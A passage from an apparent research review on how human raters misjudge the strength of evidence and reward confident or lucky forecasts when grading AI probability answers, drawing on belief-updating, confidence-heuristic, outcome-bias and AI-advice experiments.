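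A padded rationale could therefore lower the grade of a good forecast. A rater persuaded by two strong reasons might lose confidence while reading three paragraphs of history, and then prefer the answer closer to 50%. But Albertazzi and colleagues did not test AI text, and their participants had to report a belief after every clue, which may have encouraged changes. A rater usually reads the whole answer and grades it once. Raters also don't know for certain which details are irrelevant, and a detail that is irrelevant to the event may still be evidence of how careful the source is.

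### Percentages and counts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many of these biases are weaker when people see frequencies instead of probabilities. The bill, for example, is much easier to judge from counts. Of 100 similar bills, 10 pass, and 8 of those won a committee vote like this one. Of the 90 that fail, 18 won such a vote. So 8 of the 26 bills that won the vote pass, or about 31%. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to remember to add it.

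Kahneman and Tversky had anticipated in 1983 that stating problems in frequencies weakens the biases. They accepted the point in 1996, but replied that the biases largely persist. Later evidence on base-rate neglect supports them. Benjamin and colleagues cite two literature reviews, from 1996 and 2007, which both concluded that frequencies reduce the neglect but do not eliminate it.

Gigerenzer also complained that representativeness is so vague that someone can fit it to almost any result afterwards. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people largely agree about which outcomes are representative, even without a definition. The weak evidence for exact matching partly supports Gigerenzer's complaint, but the complaint does not affect the estimates of d, which measure how much weight people give the prior, not why. His point about frequencies matters more for grading. If an AI answer gives "31%"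 without the counts, the rater has to combine the base rate and the evidence in the format where people neglect base rates most.

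## The view that the error depends on the strength of the evidence

People may revise their beliefs too little in some cases and too much in others because they can tell which way evidence should move them more easily than how far. Someone who hears that a candidate did well in a debate knows that the candidate's chances went up, but not whether by one point or ten. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people who are unsure how far to revise choose a moderate amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence.

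This would also explain why laboratory studies mostly find underinference. Augenblick and colleagues went through the 21 papers in Benjamin's review that use two equally reliable signals, such as a red or a blue chip drawn from a bag. Whenever people saw a single signal, it pointed to the right bag at least 60% of the time. That leaves out the weakest evidence, where the theory predicts overinference.

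### One card from an unknown deck

Augenblick and colleagues tested the idea on 500 people online. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. If 60% of the green deck's cards were spades and 60% of the purple deck's were diamonds, a spade made the green deck 60% likely. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from cards that were barely more than 50% reliable to cards that were about 95% reliable. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to work out. Five randomly chosen participants could win $100, and more accurate answers improved their chances.

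Nearly everyone revised in the right direction. People treated the weakest cards as if they were more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as if they were about two-thirds as strong. They revised too much when a card's reliability was below about 64% and too little when it was above that. A few cards carried no information, and 96% of the people who saw one answered exactly 50%. The overinference from weak cards therefore doesn't come from a reluctance to leave a belief unchanged.

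### The formula for perceived strength

A short formula fits the answers well:

perceived strength = k × strength^β

Strength is the signal strength defined earlier. The estimates from the card experiment are k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. (RLHF papers use β for something else, the rationality parameter, which says how reliably raters choose the output with the higher reward.)

Evidence that should move a person from 50% to 90% has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a strength of ln 9, or 2.20. Its perceived strength is 0.88 × 2.20^0.76, or 1.60, which corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, so the person ends at 83%. Evidence that should move a person from 50% to 55% has a strength of 0.20 and a perceived strength of 0.26, so the person ends at 56%. The last column of the table gives the c that each case implies in Grether's notation.

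| Correct answer from an even prior | Answer under the formula | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.91 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

The formula follows from a theory in which people make a rough estimate of the strength of the evidence, know that it is rough, and shade it towards the strength they expect of evidence in general. β measures how much they trust the estimate. It equals the variance of true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's errors, both on a logarithmic scale. A person who makes no errors has a β and a k of 1 and follows Bayes' rule. A β of 0.76 means that the variance of the errors is about a third of the variance of the strengths. In another version of the theory, people look at only some of the features that determine strength, and β is the share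 they look at.

### Practice, reflection and confidence

If rough estimates cause the error, people with better estimates should show less of it. The regressions in the card experiment measure the error by how quickly c falls as the evidence gets stronger. Under Bayes' rule, c wouldn't fall at all. Participants also took a three-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it. People who got all three questions right still made the error, but a smaller one. Their c fell by about 0.18 for each unit of signal strength, compared with about 0.48 for people who got none right.

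Practice also reduced the error. In the same regressions, c fell by roughly 0.5 per unit in the first of the 12 rounds and by 0.07 in the last, which is too little to distinguish from zero. This suggests that experienced raters might avoid the error, but in a follow-up with another 500 people, most of it remained after 15 rounds, although it did shrink. Both groups also practised repeatedly on the same kind of problem, whereas a rater may go from interest rates to a merger to a court case within an hour.

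In the follow-up, people who said they were less certain of their answers seemed to show more of the error, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. *Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link across many kinds of decision. In 93% of the experiments, people's choices responded less to the relevant facts when they were less sure which choice was best.

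The follow-up also varied the prior between one-half, one-third and one-quarter. The estimates were k = 0.89 and β = 0.61, with the switch at 68%. People neglected the prior when the evidence was strong but not when it was weak. The average neglect was mild, with d at about 0.94 for the whole experiment, compared with 0.60 in Benjamin's pooled data. Augenblick and colleagues conveyed the prior by showing people two, three or four decks, which may have made it easier to keep in mind.

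### Basketball fans and betting markets

Card problems resemble a mathematics exam, so the researchers also asked 500 American basketball fans to judge an NBA game as it unfolded. The fans learned the probability that a team would win in a given situation, then heard that the team had scored or missed, and gave a new probability. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The researchers took the correct answers from an online calculator based on past games. The fans treated first-quarter events as about 1.6 times as strong as they were and fourth-quarter events as less than two-thirds as strong, moving from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

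The values for the fans were quite different, with k at 0.40 and β at 0.41, which put the switch from overreaction to underreaction at about 55% instead of 64%. Evidence worth 60% from an even prior would take a card player to 61% but a fan to only 57%, so card players would overreact to the same evidence that fans would underreact to. Nobody has estimated k and β for raters, and neither pair of values can be assumed to apply to them. This also makes it hard to run the formula backwards to work out what the evidence was really worth.

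Betting and financial markets allow a test with real money, but nobody knows the correct probabilities there, so the researchers compared how much a market's implied probability moved with how much its uncertainty fell. They measured movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement and the fall in uncertainty must be equal on average. If a price implies 50%, then 53%, then 50% again, the movement is 0.0018 but uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such reversal proves nothing, but if reversals are common, traders are reacting to news that contains very little information.

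The sports data covered over five million bets on about 260,000 games in five sports. In each sport, the odds moved too much early in the game, when a typical event reveals little, and too little later, except in the final period of ice hockey. Options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018 showed the same pattern, with too much movement until about ten trading days before the options expired. The consistency is impressive, but these data can't isolate the cause as the card experiment can, because a price isn't one person's belief, the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for signal strength, and base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement.

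### More than two possible outcomes

All the tests with cards and games had two possible answers. Forecasting questions often have more, such as how many times the central bank will cut its rate this year. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) found that the number of possible answers alone can reverse the error. They recruited 3,856 people for the familiar task with bags of red and blue balls but varied the number of bags from 2 to 11. On average, people revised too little with two bags but too much with three, and the over-reaction was greatest with 11.

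Suppose there are five equally likely bags, with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 red balls out of 100. Drawing a red ball should raise the chance that it came from the reddest bag from 20% to only 28%, because a red ball also fits the bags with 50 and 60 red balls fairly well. Ba and colleagues argue that people can't keep all five bags in mind, so they concentrate on the bag that a red ball is most typical of. This applies Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness to attention. In their account, people then process the evidence imprecisely, which pulls their answers back towards equal probabilities for all the bags. With two bags, this imprecision usually has the larger effect and people underreact, while with more bags the misplaced attention usually does and they overreact.

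In the model's attention step, people act as if they had seen the ball 1.85 times. In the processing step, they give 70% weight to the resulting belief and 30% to equal probabilities. The processing step alone accounts for the answers with two bags almost perfectly, but with more bags it captures only 36% of the predictable variation. The two steps together capture 92%.

Other experiments tested the role of attention directly. After people saw the ball, they focused overwhelmingly on the most typical bag, and they over-reacted more when the researchers limited their attention. When the researchers removed the cue that made one bag stand out, people under-reacted even with five bags. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) found that without such a cue, people under-react more in complex problems than in simple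 ones. Complexity therefore does not always make people over-react. The main averages also exclude answers that moved in the wrong direction, which makes the typical reaction look larger. The researchers had announced this exclusion in advance.

Suppose a rater considers five possibilities, from zero to four rate cuts this year, and reads a weak jobs report. The report fits four cuts best. One AI answer raises the chance of four cuts from 20% to 28%, and another raises it to 40%. A rater who is thinking mainly about four cuts may prefer 40%, and think the first answer fails to commit because it considers the other outcomes.

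The error also depends on how surprising the evidence is, even with two bags. When one bag started at 70%, people tended to over-react to a ball that pointed to the less likely bag and under-react to one that confirmed the more likely bag. They moved their beliefs in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after confirming evidence as after surprising evidence. This resembles the moderation effect, but Ba and colleagues attribute it to the pull towards equal probabilities, which can lower a belief below 70% when the confirming evidence is weak.

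### Evidence with several features

The strength of real evidence usually depends on several features. A poll, for example, is more informative if the lead and the sample are large and the election is near. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose that people start from the value they are used to for each feature and adjust it only as far as they pay attention to that feature. If they neglect one feature, they over-react when it makes the evidence weak and under-react when it makes the evidence strong, which is the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found. But neglecting one feature can also make people too sensitive to another, so they may over-react to both weak and strong evidence.

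In an earlier version of the work, Bastianello and Imas (2025), *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, people forecast a firm's profits after an unexpected rise or fall. The correct revision depends on the size of the surprise and on its persistence, the share that carries over to the next month. The forecasters acted as if they averaged the true persistence with a default of 0.9, giving the true figure a weight of only 0.4. If the true persistence is 0.1, they behave as if it were 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.58. Even if they read the surprise correctly, they will raise the forecast by 5.8 instead of 1 after a surprise of 10, and by about 23 instead of 4 after a surprise of 40. They over-react both times, and the error is larger for the stronger evidence.

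The same thing could happen with a small poll. As with Griffin and Tversky's coins, signal strength is roughly proportional to the lead multiplied by the sample size. A rater who assumes the usual 1,000 respondents when there were only 100 will treat the poll as ten times stronger than it is, whether the lead is narrow or wide. An AI answer that discounts the poll properly will look too timid to that rater in both cases.

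Telling people what to look at may not be enough to correct the error. When Bastianello and Imas drew attention to persistence, people became more sensitive to it but less sensitive to the size of the surprise. Similarly, a reminder to check sample sizes could make raters look less carefully at the lead.

### Bold forecasts and sluggish ones

For questions with two possible outcomes, the view predicts that raters will find strong but justified forecasts overconfident. If the evidence raises the correct probability of a rate cut from 50% to 90%, a rater with the card players' k and β raises their own estimate only to 83%. Given a choice between forecasts of 90% and 78%, that rater picks 78% because it is closer to 83%.

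Raters should also find a forecast sluggish if it barely moves on weak news. But with the card players' values, a belief that starts at 50% never moves more than about 1.5 percentage points too far after a single report, so one weak report would rarely lead a rater to choose the wrong forecast. The error can grow much larger when many weak reports arrive in a row. Suppose ten minor reports all point towards a cut, and each alone would move a 50% prior to 52%. Together they justify 69%, but a rater who revises after each one reaches 78% and prefers a forecast of 80% to the correct 69%.

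If the same rater treats the ten reports as one body of evidence and applies the formula to the total, the answer is 68%, slightly too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the rater divides up the evidence, which the formula doesn't specify. Augenblick and colleagues found, as Griffin and Tversky had, that people react less to several cards than to one card as strong as all of them combined. So a rater may under-react to a long list of reasons in one answer but over-react to the same reasons if they arrive over several weeks.

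If five weak reports favour a cut and five oppose it, the rater's belief swings back and forth more than it should and ends near where it began. The rater may then think that a forecaster who correctly stayed close to 50% throughout was ignoring the news.

### What the account does not explain

The theory assumes that people know which way the evidence points, but raters often won't. Strong wage growth might mean that the economy can cope without a rate cut, or that households are catching up after a bad year. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to under-react when they are unsure of the direction, because a sensible guess is then to revise their beliefs very little. They also accept that people may ignore very weak evidence or misjudge strength in a consistent way, as they might with a vivid anecdote. They don't have a detailed theory of the middling strength that people fall back on,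 so they can't predict how strong evidence in a new subject must be before people switch from over-reacting to under-reacting.

The formula predicts that people won't revise their beliefs after seeing evidence with no information, because its strength is zero. That held for the blank cards, but Albertazzi and colleagues found that people who read the theft story changed their answers after most of the irrelevant clues. An irrelevant detail in a story is harder to recognize as useless than a card from two identical decks, and AI answers are closer to stories. Fan and colleagues also found that the question being asked could reverse the error, which the formula doesn't account for.

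Distrust could also produce similar errors. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proposes that people don't fully believe what they are told about how reliable the evidence is, and rely partly on their own view. They under-react if they privately think the evidence is worthless and over-react if they think it is conclusive. This could apply to raters, because they often know the evidence only through the AI's description. A rater who stops at 83% when the cited evidence justifies 90% may have misjudged its strength, or may reasonably doubt that the AI reported it accurately.

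## The view that raters reward confidence and lucky outcomes

A rater can weigh the evidence correctly and still give the wrong grade. For example, a rater who correctly puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 65% should prefer a 60% forecast to a 90% one, because it is closer. The rater may still choose the 90% forecast because its author sounds more knowledgeable or, after the meeting, because the central bank did cut rates.

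### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People who use the confidence heuristic take a confident statement as a sign that the speaker knows more. Price and Stone (2004) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to an early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, although both advisers had called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly.

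A shorter series shows what is wrong with that choice. Two advisers each expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. One gave every stock a 70% chance of rising, and the other gave every stock 95%. Both were right about seven stocks, but their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.27. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the more confident adviser's score.

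In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought the adviser knew. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone concluded that people assume a confident adviser is both better informed and right more often. This belief is partly mistaken, but it is about the adviser, not the stocks. A rater who has followed a model for a month might likewise remember its confident forecasts as more successful than they were.

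Confident people tend to be right more often, though the link can be weak, so a listener who knows nothing else about them has some reason to trust them. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when listeners also learn whether an adviser was right. They asked 184 people to guess the weights of people in photographs. After each guess, participants saw a fictional adviser's estimate, revised their own, and then learned the true weight. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and cautious ones 30%, and each adviser was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row. In a second study with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights.

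| Average credibility rating | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw that the adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Participants saw that the adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Participants saw no results | 3.54 | 3.20 |

So overconfidence backfired when people could see the errors. People who couldn't see them rated the confident adviser higher and followed that adviser more closely. On average, they moved their own estimates 93% of the way to a confident adviser's advice, compared with 60% for a cautious adviser's. Another group could pay to learn whether the adviser was right. Of those with a cautious adviser, 53% paid at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser.

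Most raters of forecasts resemble the people who saw no results. They may also be less inclined to check confident answers, so they would miss more of the mistakes in them. Calibration alone doesn't seem to increase trust much either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people used forecasts of rain or loan outcomes from one of several systems. They reported about the same trust whether or not the system was calibrated, even when it assigned probabilities at random.

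### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants and found that people did not prefer a flat prediction to a percentage, which they would have done if they simply liked certainty. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games using advice drawn from betting markets. The researchers varied how the adviser phrased the advice. The table compares the ratings, using the results quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post.

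| Wording of the advice | Rating |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance" that the team will win | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "I am X% confident" that it will win | Same as a flat prediction |
| It "will probably win" | Lower than a flat prediction |
| "I am not sure but" it will win | Lower than without the opening words |
| "I am very confident" that it will win | Higher than without the opening words |

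People objected when an adviser seemed unsure, but not when the game itself was hard to predict. They followed the uncertain advice as often as the certain advice. More than 80% chose an adviser who gave approximate percentages over one who made flat predictions. In later work on numerical estimates, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval generally made people somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own.

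These results conflict less with Price and Stone's than they seem to. Price and Stone's students compared two sets of probabilities, one more extreme than the other. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with unqualified predictions, so nobody had to choose between 60% and 90%. They also found that the preference for uncertain advice grew as the stated probability rose, so people may well prefer a 90% forecast to a 60% one.

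The wording of a hedged claim may matter more to raters than the amount of doubt it expresses. Raters are likely to prefer "There is a 65% chance of a cut" to "I am not sure, but a cut looks likely", even if both express the same amount of doubt. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes "probably", one of the most common hedges, as the one exception to the finding that people accept uncertain advice. AI graders can also prefer confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to interview questions, giving hedged answers an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

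Raters may also differ in how they react to confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a test of cognitive reflection, as the card experiment did. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. This held for financial advice, product performance and sport.

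Two raters who both put the chance of a cut at 75% could therefore disagree about the 90% forecast, with one admiring it and the other distrusting it. Hiring reflective raters might not help, because they might mark down a justified 97% if the answer didn't make clear why the case was so strong. Enjoying demanding thought, a different kind of thoughtfulness, may even make raters favor overconfidence. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed such thought seemed more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

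Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if it is lower on average. It is sensible to reward this, since a forecaster who gives 95% to some events and 55% to others may be able to tell which are more certain. But a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot notice this variation.

### Calling the winner

Forecasts can also earn credit for naming the right winner. Naborn and Bogard (2024) showed 164 online participants two forecasts of an election. One pundit predicted that Smith would win by 9 percentage points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3, so the first pundit missed the margin by 6 points and the second by 4. Participants preferred the first pundit by a bit more than half a standard deviation. A follow-up paper in 2025 reports fifteen studies in which lay people typically judged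 forecasts this way.

The preference for a forecaster who picks the right winner depends on how much the winner matters. In another study, 443 people judged two fans' predictions for a game in which the Wildcats were ahead by 2. One fan had predicted the Wildcats ahead by 10, which was off by 8 points, and the other had predicted the Bulldogs ahead by 3, which was off by 5. People favoured the first fan less when these were half-time scores than when they were final scores. The framing of a grading question might therefore weaken the preference.

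These people have an obvious defence, since someone who wants to know who will govern the country has good reason to care about the winner's name and not the margin. Naborn and Bogard reply that the forecaster who named the last winner isn't necessarily the best one to ask about the next. In a simulated tournament built from professional forecasts of American football, forecasters chosen for naming the winner were about 4% less likely to name the next winner than those chosen for small errors. This is a fair reply, but the difference is small and comes from one sport.

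On a single yes-or-no question, a forecast on the right side of 50% always has a better Brier score than one on the wrong side. Over several questions, however, a forecaster with more correct calls can have a worse average score. Suppose two events both happen. A forecaster who gave each 55% was on the right side twice and has an average Brier score of 0.20. A forecaster who gave 95% and 45% was on the right side only once but has a better average of 0.15. A rater who counts correct calls would choose the forecaster with the worse score.

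Raters might also reward overconfidence directly because of a related preference. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* reports 16 studies of numerical predictions, such as tomorrow's high temperature. People cared a lot about whether a prediction was almost exactly right, and each further increase in error mattered less to them. They often preferred a prediction with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of a larger miss, according to INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026). By contrast, the Brier score squares the error, so large misses count for much more.

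These studies of quantities don't establish that people judge probabilities in the same way, but if people do, they will favour false certainty. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 100% is off by 0 points seven times in ten and by 100 points the other three, an average of 30. A forecaster who correctly answers 70% is off by 30 points seven times in ten and by 70 points the other three, an average of 42. A rater who judges by distance from the outcome will therefore prefer the forecaster who is always certain, and a rater who gives less weight to each additional point of error will prefer that forecaster more strongly.

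### When a 70% forecast fails

Suppose one AI answer gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate, another gives 40%, and the bank holds. The 70% forecast scores worse, with a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.16. But if 70% was the correct probability, the bank would hold three times in ten, and over many such questions the 70% forecasts would average 0.21 and the 40% forecasts 0.30. A rater who marks down the 70% forecast merely because the cut didn't happen shows outcome bias, letting the result affect the grade independently of the quality of the judgment.

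The result is relevant if the rater doesn't know the correct probability. Suppose the rater thought 70% and 40% were equally likely to be the correct chance of a cut. A decision to hold is twice as probable if the chance of a cut was 40% (60% against 30%), so the rater should now favour the 40% forecast by 2 to 1, which is a modest preference and well short of proof. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, similarly allow that a bad result can be fair evidence that the person who made the decision knew something the judge doesn't. To rule this out, they gave their subjects all the relevant information.

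In one experiment, 40 people judged choices between gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. People rated his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30, and they rated the same choice, made on the same information, higher when it turned out well. When he took the gamble, they rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

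People judge decisions by their results even when they think they shouldn't. In Baron and Hershey's experiment about surgery, seven of the eight subjects who were asked said results should not affect their ratings, but those seven still gave better ratings when the operation succeeded. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 people. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 standard deviations in one version, where the patient or the physician made the decision, and 1.1 in the other. It was still 0.64 among people who said results should not count.

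Those gaps are larger than in the original study, where they ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. This is likely because subjects in the original study saw both results and often remembered their earlier rating, while each person in the replication saw only one result. Raters who grade a forecast after the event also see only one result, so the larger figures may be the better guide. However, the decisions in these experiments were about surgery and gambles, not forecasts. Outcome bias also cannot affect a rater who grades before anyone knows the result, although the confidence heuristic can.

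Knowing the result can also change how likely a rater thinks it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome rate it as having been more likely than people who don't know it, an error called hindsight bias. After the bank holds, one rater may decide that a cut was never likely and mark down the 70% forecast for that reason. Another may still think 70% was right and mark it down anyway. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in advance to isolate the second reaction.

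### Separating belief from taste

Asking for the rater's own probability once, before the choice, would help separate the two, but asking at several points would reveal more. The rater would give a probability for the rate cut at the start, another after reading the jobs report, and a third after reading the two AI answers but before choosing between them. On questions where Bayes' rule gives a known answer, the first two probabilities would measure how well the rater weighs evidence. The third would show whether the AI answers changed the rater's mind.

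The most informative test would offer raters two forecasts equally far above and below their own estimate, such as 95% and 65% for a rater at 80%. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score under the rater's own estimate, so raters with no preference for confidence should split evenly between them. If the rater's estimate rises to 88% after reading the answers, the confident answer has persuaded them, and choosing 95% follows from their new belief. If it stays at 80% and raters still mostly choose 95%, belief does not explain the choice.

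With many such choices, the experimenter could estimate both influences at once by extending the Bradley–Terry model. Let a and b be the two forecasts and r the rater's own probability just before choosing:

log odds of choosing a = β × [(b − r)² − (a − r)²] + γ × (|a − 0.5| − |b − 0.5|)

The first bracket is forecast a's advantage in expected Brier score, as judged by the rater. Here β is the rationality parameter, not the exponent in the formula for perceived strength. The second bracket measures how much more extreme forecast a is, and γ is the taste for extreme forecasts. In the example, the first bracket is zero and the second is 0.30. If 62% of raters choose the 95% forecast, the log odds are 0.49 and γ is about 1.6. A γ of zero would mean that confidence affects the choice only by changing the rater's beliefs.

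Sah and colleagues came close to this design with human advisers. They recorded participants' estimates before and after the advice and had participants rate the adviser. When participants could see how accurate the adviser was, confidence affected the credibility ratings but had no significant effect on how far people moved their estimates, which depended mainly on accuracy. The correlation between rating and movement was 0.44 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The researchers note that the measure of movement may have been less reliable, so the results suggest but don't prove that raters have a separate taste for confidence.

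Asking for a probability could also change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. A rater who has just written down 65% may feel bound to choose the 60% forecast, even if in ordinary work they would have picked the 90% forecast without forming an estimate. The experimenter could check for this by asking only half the raters for probabilities and comparing the two groups' choices.

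## Experiments in which people judge AI advice or another person's revision

Experiments on AI advice record people's probabilities before and after they read the advice, but do not ask them to grade it. In other experiments, people judge a forecaster from a record of successes and failures, or predict how someone else will revise a belief, and both tasks are closer to what a rater does.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

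In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each. For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The DGP in the title, short for data-generating process, is the hidden way the AI arrives at its advice. A $6 bonus rewarded accuracy, and the first and final answers were equally likely to count towards it. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of first and final answers.

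The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases and their final answers in 66%, so they gained less than a third of what they could have gained by copying the AI. They left their answer unchanged in 79% of rounds, and 32 people never changed an answer.

How much people changed their answers depended heavily on their initial beliefs. When they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their answers changed by less than one percentage point on average. When the AI contradicted a belief that strong, their answers changed by 20 to 29 points, compared with only about 8 points when it contradicted a belief close to 50%.

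Bayes' rule implies almost the opposite. The AI's answer was "over" 2.75 times as often for people over 21 as for people under 21, and "under" four times as often for people under 21 as for people over 21. The table applies those likelihood ratios to four starting points. The two middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range of answers.

| First answer | AI's advice | Bayes' rule | Grether's rule, fitted | Inertial rule, fitted | Average final answer |
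|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 10% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 62% | 54% | 53% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 40% | 49% | 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 91% | 74% | 78% |

In the first row, people moved 29 points when Bayes' rule implied a move of about 4. In the second row, they moved 8 points when it implied 24.

### Why Grether's rule fits badly

The fitted exponents, c = 0.51 and d = 0.78, are both below 1, as in most of the experiments with bags and chips. But Grether's rule explains only 42% of the predictable variation in the average answers.

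The fitted rule predicts smaller moves from extreme beliefs than from those near the middle, but people made larger moves from extreme beliefs. When c and d are both 1, "over" multiplies the odds by 2.75 whatever the starting belief, which adds 24 points to a belief of 45% but only about 4 points to a belief of 2.5%. A d below 1 allows larger moves away from extreme beliefs, but the fitted rule still adds only about 7 points at 2.5%, compared with 17 at 45%. As long as the prior has any weight, the predicted move also shrinks to zero as a contradicted belief approaches zero.

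A rule called weighted inertial updating does much better. It assumes that people move part of the way to the nearest belief compatible with the advice. In the simplest version, "more likely over 21" is compatible with any belief of 50% or more, so someone at 60% doesn't change their belief, while someone at 2.5% moves 56% of the way to 50%. This version has one adjustable number and captures 91% of the predictable variation. The version in the table, which lets people take "more likely over" to mean at least 68% and "more likely under" to mean at most 41%, captures 95%.

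Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped devise the inertial rule, but a rival from other researchers, the contraction rule, did about as well, also capturing 91%. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief, such as 30% of the way to 85% when the AI's answer is "over". The rule wrongly implies that someone who is already 95% sure becomes less sure when the AI's answer matches theirs.

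Averages can hide differences between people. When Kovach and colleagues looked at individuals, Grether's rule better described how about a third of them revised their beliefs, and the flexible inertial rule better described the other two-thirds. A pool of raters probably includes both kinds of people.

The large moves may have been reasonable. The Bayesian column is calculated as if each first answer were well calibrated, but people typically gave that answer within four seconds. Answers above 96% were especially common, even though people were right only 62% of the time. Someone who answers that hastily has good reason to back down when contradicted. The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of what the participant noticed in the photograph, which is unlikely because both judged the same face.

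The results near 50% support the view that people revise too little. The results at the extremes look more like neglect of the prior, and resemble Ba and colleagues' finding that people over-react to surprising evidence and under-react to confirming evidence. The view that the error depends on signal strength does not explain the difference, because the AI gave the same two messages throughout, and both were strong enough that this view predicts under-reaction every time.

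### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The researchers told the other half that it was right about 76% of the time and showed them its success rates for people over and under 21 beside every piece of advice. The informed group had the numbers needed for the Bayesian column above, yet they revised in nearly the same way as the uninformed group and were no more accurate.

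One likely reason is that the uninformed group had already guessed the AI's accuracy fairly well. In a survey at the end, they put it at 67% on average, and the informed group put it at 68%. People also can't tell from an overall rate whether the AI is reliable on a particular face.

People's own opinions of the AI mattered more. On average, they gave its advice a weight of 0.34, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means going all the way to what its advice implies. People who rated the AI ten points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and people who were ten points more confident in their own first answers gave it about 0.03 less. Showing raters a model's accuracy will therefore probably change little if they already have a fair idea of it.

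### Evidence that the person and the AI share

Professionals can underuse AI advice too, even when it comes as a precise probability. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how radiologists combined their own reading of an X-ray with an AI's prediction, such as the probability of pneumonia. As Kovach and colleagues recount, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the information behind the AI's predictions and the information they already had.

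These two errors can shift a person's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI then flags the X-ray, which it normally does four times as often for patients with pneumonia as for patients without it. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the AI flags every X-ray with such a shadow, whether or not the patient is ill, the flag adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent but underweights it, with a c of 0.5, multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4 and ends at 6 to 1, or 86%, which is still too high.

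If a rater and an AI have read the same news, the rater may count it twice. For example, a rater who formed an opinion from the jobs report may count the report again when an AI answer cites it. Giving the AI's answer too little weight fits the view that people revise their beliefs too little, but an experiment that ignored this shared information would misjudge how much people should have revised.

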